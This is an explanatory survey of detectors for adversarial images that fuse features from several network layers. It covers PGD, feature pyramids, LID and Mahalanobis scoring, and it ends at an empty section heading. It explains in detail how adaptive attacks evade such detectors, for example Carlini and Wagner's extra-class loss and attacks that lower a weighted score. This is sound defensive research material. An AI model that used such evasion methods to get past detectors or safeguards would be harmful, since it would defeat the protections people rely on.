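# Detecting adversarial images by combining features from several layers and scales

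## Adversarial examples, feature pyramids and how a detector is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a panda. A classifier labels the photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then gives it a different label. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and have since proposed many defences. Some retrain the model to label the altered images correctly. Others leave the model (the base classifier) unchanged and add a detector, a second function that labels each input adversarial or clean, so that the system can reject any input the detector flags.

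Several of these defences exploit the way image networks process a picture. A convolutional network passes the image through many layers, which produce grids of numbers called feature maps. These maps become coarser and more abstract in later layers. The attacker wants to change the network's final output. Multi-layer defences assume that an image which fools the last layer still leaves traces in earlier layers or at another resolution, and that a rule can detect those traces by combining information from several places, which is called fusion. Whether this works depends a great deal on whether the attacker knows the rule, so how the designers test a defence matters almost as much as its design.

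### Perturbations and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r such that the classifier f gave f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its valid range. Finding the exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it by optimisation. They found a change that was hard to see for each image on every network they studied.

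These changes did far more damage than random noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left about half the answers right. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images. This property, called transferability, is useful to an attacker who cannot inspect the system.

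In most later work, researchers fix how much the attacker may change an image and ask how much damage is possible within that limit, instead of looking for the smallest change that causes an error. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and setting it requires a measure of distance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the three common measures: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2), and the largest change to any single pixel (L∞).

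*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) uses a common L∞ setting of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may go up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image (32 × 32 × 3) at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

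An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the tests in this field use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. It repeats one update:

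$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that increases as the network's answer gets worse. PGD changes the image to increase the loss while keeping the weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images.

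In each round, the attacker first computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker then keeps only the gradient's signs and moves every value by the step size α in the direction of its sign. Finally, the projection Π returns any value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value whose gradient is always positive reaches the upper limit in four steps and stays there, while others may move back and forth. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the chosen wrong label in the loss and moves the values to lower the loss instead. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

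Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to treat survival against PGD as a sign of robustness. They restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at different images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find images with much higher losses. Their own networks, trained on PGD examples, had a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10, meaning that they classified 46% of the images correctly under iterative attack.

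The conjecture has held up well enough that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for defences. However, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong PGD test may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately. A claim that a defence "withstands PGD" therefore means little without the number of steps and restarts.

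### What changes with depth

A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over its input. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, a channel, and the channels together make up the layer's feature map. At certain points the network also halves the resolution. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer version of the network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced, a 224-pixel image passes through four stages after an initial reduction:

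| Stage | Map size (cells) | Channels | Image pixels from one cell to the next | Numbers in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 4 | 802,816 |
| conv3 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 8 | 401,408 |
| conv4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 16 | 200,704 |
| conv5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 32 | 100,352 |

The grid shrinks faster than the number of channels grows, so each stage outputs half as many numbers as the one before. After conv5 the network averages each channel over its 49 cells, which leaves 2,048 numbers. The final layer computes the scores for 1,000 classes from those alone, and by then most of the information about where things are in the picture is gone.

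The content of the maps also changes from layer to layer. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, took the strongest activations in an eight-layer network and traced each back to the pixels that caused it. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh patterns and text, the fourth to parts of particular classes (dog faces, birds' legs), and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses.

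Most designers of multi-layer defences have this picture in mind, but it should be treated with a little caution. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out that such readings rest on researchers inspecting the images by eye. In the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of a layer's units looked just as meaningful as single units. The safer reading is that a layer's information lies in its whole pattern of activation, so one should not expect to find an "edge unit" or a "dog unit" that an attack visibly disrupts.

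Zeiler and Fergus also shifted, rotated and rescaled five images by small amounts and measured how much the feature vectors changed. The first layer changed dramatically and the top layer much less. Since harmless changes like these affect layers unequally, a detector that flagged an image whenever one layer changed more than another would also flag ordinary photographs taken from a slightly different position.

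### The Feature Pyramid Network

The best-known method for merging maps of different depths comes from object detection, the task of finding every object in a picture and drawing a box around it. An object detector is different from a detector of adversarial examples. Objects vary widely in size, which a plain network handles badly. A bird 20 pixels wide covers less than one cell of the 7×7 map. The 56×56 map can locate the bird, but its features are too primitive to identify it. One older remedy was to run the whole network on several resized copies of the image, which is slow.

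Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, got a similar effect from a single pass. The procedure for a 224-pixel image and ResNet-50 is as follows.

1. Run the network once and keep the last map of each stage: 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells a side.
2. Pass the 7-cell map through a 1×1 convolution. At each cell separately, this computes weighted sums of the channels, so it cuts 2,048 channels to 256 and leaves the grid alone.
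3. Double the side of the result to 14 cells by copying each cell into a 2×2 block.
4. Pass the network's own 14-cell map through another 1×1 convolution, which cuts its 1,024 channels to 256. This is the lateral connection. The two maps now have the same shape, and the procedure adds them number by number.
5. Double the sum to 28 cells and add the network's 28-cell map in the same way, then double again to 56 and add the 56-cell map.
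6. Run a 3×3 convolution over each merged map, to reduce the artefacts that the doubling introduces.

The output is a feature pyramid of four maps with 256 channels each. The finest map contains information from the deepest layer as well as its own precise positional information.

Lin and colleagues measured the gain on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 categories of object. The usual score there is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. With ResNet-50, the pyramid raised AP from 31.6 to 33.9. Nearly all of the gain was on smaller objects, roughly as one would expect from a method that restores fine detail. AP rose from 13.2 to 17.8 on small objects and fell from 47.1 to 45.8 on large ones.

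Another test isolated the effect of merging features across levels. On a fixed set of candidate regions, the full pyramid scored 33.9 and a single map scored 31.9. Removing the top-down path, so that each level kept only its own features, lowered the pyramid's score to 24.9. Using several resolutions therefore beat using a single map only when the coarse maps fed into the fine ones.

Lin and colleagues built the feature pyramid to find objects of different sizes, and their experiments involved no attacker. Researchers who later applied the architecture to adversarial examples still had to show that it helped with their problem.

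### Four kinds of fusion, and the hypothesis they share

A defence can join the feature maps themselves, as the pyramid does, by adding them or stacking them end to end and then training one classifier or detector on the result. Adding and stacking are more similar than they look because, as Lin and colleagues observe, stacking features before a prediction is equivalent to summing transformed versions of them. Joined maps keep the most information, including where in the image something odd occurs, and the detector must learn during training what counts as odd.

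Another approach uses a separate small function for each layer to score how unusual the image looks at that depth. A final rule, often a weighted sum, combines the scores into one decision. If four layers score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, the weights determine whether the 0.9 is enough to flag the image. The designer can see which layer caused an alarm, but the method reduces thousands of activations to one number per layer.

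Voting combines predicted labels instead of suspicion scores. The designer attaches a complete classifier to each of several layers and counts their votes, as in the multi-resolution self-ensemble, a classifier with no separate detector. An attacker then has to fool enough of these classifiers to change the outcome of the vote.

The same per-layer classifiers can also measure disagreement. If four of them return cat, cat, cat and dog, a vote gives "cat", whereas a detector that measures disagreement may reject the image because of the split. The measure does not need labels, since any comparison between what two layers imply will work.

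All four rely on the hypothesis that an adversarial perturbation affects layers unequally, in a pattern that clean images do not produce. Two observations make something like this plausible. First, the clean image and its altered copy have nearly identical pixels but receive different labels, so the small difference between them must become large enough to change the label somewhere in the network. Second, the PGD update uses only the loss at the end of the network, so nothing in it keeps the intermediate maps looking ordinary, and they would do so only by chance. Bryniarski and colleagues describe a line of detectors that try to exploit such differences in activation patterns.

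The hypothesis has a weak and a strong version that are easy to confuse. The weak version is that attacks leave marks in the intermediate layers if their makers ignored those layers, and the strong version is that any image that fools the classifier must leave marks there, whatever its maker does. A detector can protect a system against someone who knows which layers it uses only if the strong version is true, because that person can add those layers to the loss and search for a perturbation that changes the label without disturbing the feature maps. Testers have to try this attack on each defence to find out whether such a perturbation exists within the budget. Carlini and Wagner got past all ten of the early detectors they examined, and concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

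### Static and adaptive attacks

Each version of the hypothesis needs a different test. In a static attack, the tester makes adversarial examples against the base classifier, ignoring the detector, and then checks how many the detector catches. Carlini and Wagner call this attacker a zero-knowledge adversary. Any serious defence should pass this test, so one that fails doesn't need to be examined further.

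In an adaptive attack, the tester tailors the attack to the defence. Testers usually assume perfect knowledge, meaning that the attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector and can compute gradients through both. The attacker must then fool both with one image, which some papers call a second-round attack. Carlini and Wagner also define an intermediate case, the limited-knowledge adversary, who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute detector, attacks it, and relies on the adversarial images transferring to the real one. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of the field, divides attackers into much the same three levels of knowledge.

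Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge makes for a stronger test, because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands everyone who knows less. Success against a static attack gives no such assurance. The static figure is still useful for judging how the detector does against attackers who know nothing of it, as many real ones may.

Running an adaptive attack well is harder than it sounds. The traditional method combines the two goals into one quantity, which the attacker minimises within the budget:

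$$L(f, x', t) + \lambda \, g(x')$$

Here x' is the altered image, t the wrong label the attacker wants, g(x') the detector's suspicion score, and λ a weight the attacker must choose. If λ is too large, the search produces images that the detector accepts but the classifier still labels correctly. If it is too small, the images fool the classifier but the detector flags them. Bryniarski and colleagues call this over-optimizing for one goal "perturbation waste", and add that the right λ may change during the search.

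A successful adaptive attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. It proves that the defence can be beaten at that budget, since anyone can check the images, whereas a failed attack may only mean that the tester chose a poor loss. Carlini and Wagner warned in 2017 that the obvious choice of loss often makes a defence look considerably more robust than it is. This matters most when the people who built the defence also ran the adaptive test.

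### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and the system rejects inputs that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Either rate alone is not very informative, since a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

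The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If three clean images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 and three adversarial images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible clean-adversarial pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value under 0.5 means that the detector tends to score adversarial images lower than clean ones, which can happen when an attacker optimises against it.

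For adaptive attacks, Bryniarski and colleagues use SR@5, the share of targeted attacks that succeed and also go undetected when the defender sets the false positive rate to 5%. A higher value means a weaker defence. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images received the target label and none were detected, or that all of them received it and the detector caught 6%. SR@50, the same measure at a false positive rate of 50%, is far too lenient on the defender, because a system run that way would reject half of its legitimate inputs.

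One of their examples, a "honeypot" defence, shows how far results against static and adaptive attacks can diverge. Its designers deliberately trained weak spots into the network so that attacks would move towards them and produce a recognisable activation pattern. The detector achieved an AUROC of 0.994 against a static FGSM attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but the adaptive attack of Bryniarski and colleagues reached an SR@5 of 100% at the same budget. The designers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers at a smaller budget of 0.01, where the new attack also reached 100%.

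Even a static result that holds up can be misleading about how a detector would perform in use, because test sets often contain about as many attacks as clean images, while attacks are rarer in real traffic. Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate receives 100,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks. It catches 95 attacks and flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images, so fewer than 2 in every 100 alarms are real. For false alarms to only equal true ones at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, fifty times lower than the 5% at which many papers report results. AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

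### Gradient masking and randomised defences

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes its gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence includes a rounding step, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to step in. Such a defence can have high robust accuracy under PGD, but that accuracy can fall sharply when an attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation or uses an attack that needs no gradients.

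Expectation over transformation (EoT) attacks defences that use randomness, such as fresh noise or a random shift applied to the image on every run. The gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next, so the attacker runs the defence many times on the same image, averages the gradients and steps along the average. More runs take more computation, but with too few the attack may fail because the averaged gradient is still noisy, and a tester can easily mistake that failure for robustness.

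## Early detectors at several depths, 2016–2017

Two of the first detectors of adversarial examples looked for traces of an attack in the network's hidden layers. One attached a small detector network at a single chosen depth, and the other passed statistics from successive layers through a chain of classifiers. Both predate the use of feature pyramids for this purpose, but their designers compared depths directly. Carlini and Wagner tested both detectors in 2017, and this work led to a list of evaluation advice that can be used to judge later detectors.

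### A detector network at one depth

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, added a detector, a small convolutional network that branches off the classifier at one layer. It takes that layer's feature map as input and outputs the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. They first trained the classifier on the original images, then used one attack method to make an adversarial copy of each, giving a dataset that was half original and half adversarial. Finally, they froze the classifier's weights and trained only the detector, so the classifier's predictions did not change.

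The main tests used a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 that labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. The attacks were FGSM, a ten-step iterative version of FGSM, and DeepFool, which treats the nearest boundary between classes as flat and repeatedly takes the shortest step across it. The first two had L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. "Detectability" is the detector's share of correct decisions on a test set of half clean and half adversarial images, so guessing scores 50%. It exceeded 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%.

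The best depth for the detector depended on the attack. Against FGSM and the iterative method, it did best at a middle position, where the network has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the full resolution. Against DeepFool, it did best at a deeper position. A defender who can monitor only one layer therefore has to guess which attack is coming, which is a reasonable argument for monitoring several. Each detector in these experiments, however, read only one layer.

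Detectors also transferred unevenly between attacks. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the iterative method caught FGSM images well, but one trained on FGSM did poorly against the iterative method. *SafetyNet* (2017) compared this design with a simpler classifier that works on coarsely rounded activations. The two performed about equally on the attack they were trained on, but the simpler one transferred more reliably to other attacks.

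Metzen and colleagues also tested ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a different network (VGG-16). Detectability was at least 85% except against the iterative L2 attack at its smallest budget, where the detector did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack at three times the budget caught these small perturbations with 78% accuracy, so they evidently left traces that the first detector had not learned to recognize.

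### Training against an attacker who targets the detector

All of those figures come from static attacks. Metzen and colleagues then gave the attacker the detector's gradients as well, and changed the iterative update to

$$x_{n+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left\{x_n + \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}\right) + \sigma\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}\right)\right]\right\}$$

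Here J_cls is the classifier's loss on the correct label, J_det is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial", and σ is the weight the attacker gives to fooling the detector. A pixel value moves by the full step α when the two gradients have the same sign. If the signs differ, the two terms partly cancel, so at σ = 0.3 the value moves by only 0.4α, in the direction that increases the classifier's loss.

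With a perturbation budget of only 1/255 and σ set to 0.3 or 0.4, the attack reduced detectability close to chance while keeping the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

In response, they trained the detector against this attacker. They generated new adversarial images for each training batch instead of using a fixed set, altering each image with probability one half and drawing σ at random between 0 and 1. The attack therefore adapted to the detector as the detector learned. They worried that the two might keep adapting to each other and never settle, but found that training converged stably. The hardened detector's detectability stayed above 70% at every value of σ.

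An accuracy of 70% on an even mix of adversarial and legitimate images is clearly better than guessing, but up to 30% of the decisions are still wrong. If the errors were split equally between the two halves, the detector would let through up to 30% of the attacks and reject up to 30% of the legitimate images. The detector was also tested on the same kind of attack it was trained on, so the result does not measure how well it would work against an attacker with a better loss function.

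### Filter statistics and a cascade

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, detected adversarial images without training a second deep network. They first applied principal component analysis (PCA) to a late layer of a VGG network, using 50,000 clean ImageNet images and 4,000 adversarial ones made with the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues. PCA finds the directions along which data vary and orders them from most variation to least.

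The adversarial images were mixed in with the clean ones along the two leading directions. Along the last directions, where clean images vary very little, some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean. A classifier using these last directions separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because they reasoned that these directions contribute almost nothing to the network's output, so an attacker who knew about the detector could erase the traces there and still fool the network.

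They turned to the convolutional layers instead, and treated each filter's output as a sample of numbers, one per grid cell. For every filter they recorded the minimum, the maximum and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also projected the channel values at each cell onto PCA directions learned from clean images, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation on those images, and averaged its absolute value over the grid. This gives six numbers per filter, or 384 for a layer with 64 filters. The statistics don't record where in the image an anomaly occurs.

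The cascade then works through the layers in order:

1. A support vector machine (a classifier that separates two groups with a boundary as far as possible from both) examines the first layer's statistics.
2. If it judges the image normal, the cascade accepts the image and stops.
3. Otherwise the image goes on to the next stage, whose classifier sees the statistics of the new layer together with those of the earlier ones.
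4. The cascade calls an image adversarial only if every stage has flagged it.

The idea comes from face detection, where a fast first test handles the easy cases. In early experiments on VGG, the first layer alone was enough to identify more than 80% of normal images without mistaking any adversarial image for a normal one.

Under this rule, the stages' false positive rates multiply, and so do their detection rates. If each of five stages flags 40% of the clean images that reach it and 97% of the attacks, the whole cascade flags 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the clean images and 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of the attacks. Li and Li set each stage's threshold at a detection rate of 97% for AlexNet, an older and shallower network, and 98% for VGG. The cascade raises few false alarms, but an informed attacker's image needs to look normal at only one stage to be accepted, so each added stage gives the attacker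 another chance to evade detection.

Combining layers did help against static attacks. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the single-layer detectors and the full cascade, using the paper's layer numbers.

| Statistics from | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd layer | 57.5 | 72.1 |
| 3rd | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| 4th | 70.9 | 80.3 |
| 5th | 74.9 | 81.4 |
| 6th | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| 7th | – | 73.9 |
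| 8th | – | 74.2 |
| 9th | – | 71.2 |
| 10th | – | 74.3 |
| Cascade | 83.4 | 90.7 |

Accuracy increased with depth on AlexNet but peaked early on VGG-16, so no single layer was best for both networks here either. The cascade beat the best single layer by about four percentage points on AlexNet and more than six on VGG-16. The absolute accuracies are harder to interpret because the test set had 5,000 normal images and 2,000 adversarial ones, so a detector that labeled every image normal would have been right 71% of the time.

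Li and Li did not run an adaptive attack. They argued that their statistics give an attacker no usable gradient, and that the gradient-free search methods they had tried could handle only a few hundred variables, far fewer than an image has. Relying on the lack of a usable gradient raises the concern that the defense is close to gradient masking. Bryniarski and colleagues later got around a similar obstacle in another detector by replacing its rounding step with a smooth approximation.

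### "Detected" as one more class

Carlini and Wagner tested both designs, along with eight others, against their three levels of attacker. They considered the limited-knowledge test worth running only where the zero-knowledge attack had failed and the perfect-knowledge attack had succeeded. Their attack searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

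Z(x') holds the classifier's raw scores for each class (the logits), t is the target label, and κ sets the margin by which the target must win. The constant c, found by repeated trials, balances the size of the change against the attack's success. Because the attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, a defence is judged by how much further it forces the attacker to move the image.

To include a detector, they built a new function G with one class more than the classifier's N:

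$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

Z_F contains the classifier's scores, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8, for "dog". If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores (1 + 0.5) × 8 = 12, which is the highest score, so G returns "detected". If Z_D is −0.5, the extra class scores (1 − 0.5) × 8 = 4, so G returns "dog".

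The attacker can now replace Z with G in the ordinary attack. An image that G assigns to the target class has fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so one loss covers both goals without a separate weight to balance them. Once the target is the classifier's top class but the detector still flags the image, the inner difference reduces to Z_D × Z_t, and the attack can lower it by pushing the detector's score, Z_D, below zero. Carlini and Wagner chose this form to keep G mostly linear, because no single value of c works throughout the search if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude.

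G worked less well against a detector that measured how much the classifier's answers varied under random changes to the network. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. It computed the variation from probabilities instead of logits, which brought back the scaling problem. An attack using a different loss, summed over several fixed copies of the randomised network, then succeeded 98% of the time.

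### What happened to the two detectors

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector network on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and confirmed that it caught 99% of images from weak attacks such as FGSM. The best version they could train caught 81% of images from their own attack, which targeted only the classifier, and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. They found the detector hard to train and sensitive to its settings, so the original might have done somewhat better.

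With full knowledge of the classifier and detector, the attack fooled both at once. The mean L2 distance between the original and adversarial images rose 34%, from 0.169 on the unprotected classifier to 0.227. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by about 0.004, or one step in 255, which is too small to see. Reading a hidden layer may still have helped, since a detector trained in the same way on the image itself raised the distance by less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

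Attacks also succeeded without access to the trained detector. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, 84% of the images made to evade a substitute detector also evaded the real one, and 28% more distortion raised the share to 98%. These results don't show whether the hardened detector can be defeated, because Carlini and Wagner describe training only on fixed adversarial images.

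The cascade failed before reaching an adaptive test. Even after training on examples from the new attack, its first stage caught 62% of attacks at a 37% false positive rate on MNIST, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner calculated false positive rates of 92% and 98% for the whole cascade, but they assumed that it accepts an image only if every stage does. In the October 2017 version of Li and Li's paper, the cascade instead rejects an image only if every stage flags it, so those two figures would not follow. It would still perform poorly under this rule, because the whole cascade can catch no more attacks than its first stage. Lowering that stage's threshold to catch more would raise a false positive rate that is already high. These tests used small images, whereas Li and Li had worked on ImageNet.

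Li and Li had also suggested blurring images with a 3×3 average to undo an attack. Carlini and Wagner did test this defense against an attacker who knows about it. A blur is equivalent to a convolutional layer at the front of the network, so they attacked the network with the blur included. The distance between the original and adversarial images did not increase.

### The advice, and who took it

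Carlini and Wagner drew several recommendations from these failures. Designers should test against strong iterative attacks, since the detector network's 99% on weak attacks was little guide to its performance on a better one, and show that an attacker who knows how the detector works fails to evade it. They should report detection and false positive rates as well as accuracy, including the detection rate at 1% false positives. They should test on more than MNIST, where one PCA-based detector had worked only because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always zero. They should also release their code, which had not been released for seven of the ten defences.

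Later work followed this advice unevenly. In *DLA*, Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) ran the informed attack on their own detector, using Carlini and Wagner's method, and reported that it needed more distortion on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bryniarski and colleagues tested other people's detectors, reported attack success at fixed false positive rates with full curves, and published their code. Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022) followed the advice about rates and datasets in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*. Their detector caught between 91.7% and 95.4% of attacks on ImageNet at 1% false positives, but all five attacks targeted only the classifier. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), who train detectors against adaptive attacks, complained that most evaluations still assumed an attacker with no information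 about the detector.

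## Distance scores from each layer, joined into one verdict

The detector network and the cascade learned to recognize attacks from examples. Several detectors that followed between 2018 and 2020 start instead by recording how the classifier represents clean training images at each chosen layer. They then measure where a new input lies relative to those records and combine the measurements into one decision. The last layer alone is unreliable for detection. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that even a small perturbation can make an adversarial image indistinguishable there from genuine members of the wrong class.

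### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score that estimates how many dimensions the data around a point seem to fill. Doubling the radius multiplies a circle's area by four and a ball's volume by eight. In m dimensions the factor is 2^m, so the score estimates m from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image.

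To score an image at one layer, the detector draws 100 clean training images at random and computes the Euclidean distance between their activations and those of the new image. It keeps the k nearest (20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10). If r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, the estimate of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) \approx \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

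With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of 4/2, 4/3 and 4/4 are 0.69, 0.29 and 0. Their sum is 0.98, so the LID is 3/0.98, or about 3.1. With neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it rises to about 19. In a space of many dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so neighbours at nearly equal distances suggest a high dimension. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so doubling them all leaves it unchanged. LID therefore measures how the distances are spread, not how far away the clean images are.

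Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to score high because their neighbours should span more dimensions. Natural images of one class occupy a thin region with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An attacker may change every pixel, which tends to push the image just off that region. Its neighbours then come from several such regions, which together span more dimensions than any single region.

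The detector computes one local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) score for each layer. On a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, this gave 26 scores per image, because the detector also scored the input, the pooling steps and the final probabilities. A classifier was then trained on these scores to separate adversarial images from clean ones. Images with random noise of the same size as the attack were labeled as clean, so that the classifier would not just learn to flag noise.

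### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured the distance to the nearest class centre. They averaged each channel over its grid, so a layer with 256 channels gives 256 numbers. From the clean training images they computed the mean vector μ for every class, and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the numbers vary around those means and how they vary together. The score at layer ℓ is

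$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c\; -\left(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\right)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\left(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\right)$$

where f_ℓ(x) is the averaged feature vector and c runs over the classes. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a distance that counts in standard deviations. Suppose two channels vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with 0.1. An image that is off by 1 in the first channel adds (1/2)² = 0.25 to the squared distance. If it is off by 1 in the second, it adds (1/0.1)² = 100.

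So the score reacts strongly to small deviations in directions where clean images hardly vary. Li and Li abandoned such directions because an informed attacker could erase the traces there, and the same concern applies here.

The choice of distance has some theoretical support at the last hidden layer. A standard classifier's final step has the same mathematical form as a classifier that assumes the points in each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Lee and colleagues checked this by assigning images to the class with the nearest mean, which matched the original classifier's accuracy. The argument doesn't apply to the earlier layers, where the score is supported only by its results.

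Before taking the final score, the detector also shifts the image by one small step in the direction that raises it:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x M(x)\right)$$

This has the form of an FGSM step, but the defender uses it to make the image look more normal. In their experiments, the step widened the gap between normal and abnormal inputs.

### How logistic regression weights the layers

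Both detectors now have a list of numbers, one per layer, and both turn it into a decision by logistic regression. With three layers and scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the estimated probability that an image is adversarial is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is high for the adversarial images in the training set and low for the clean ones. A layer that doesn't help to separate the two ends up with a weight near zero. (The Mahalanobis score is higher for normal images, so its weights have the opposite sign.)

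As an invented example, suppose training on LID scores produces weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 and an offset of −8, and the system rejects images when p exceeds 0.5.

| Image | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Weighted sum with offset | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 8 | 3 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Photograph with an odd texture | 16 | 8 | 3 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| Static attack | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
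| Attack adjusted to the detector | 11 | 9 | 4.5 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

The odd texture raises the first layer's score a lot, but that layer has a small weight, so the system accepts the photograph. It also accepts the adjusted attack, which still scores above the ordinary photograph at every layer. An attacker facing a weighted sum can pass by lowering the total, without making the image look normal at any layer. The most efficient way is to target whichever layer gives the largest reduction for the least change to the image.

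The weights also depend on the attack that the designers used in training, which causes the same transfer problem that Metzen and colleagues found with their detector network.

### Results against static attacks

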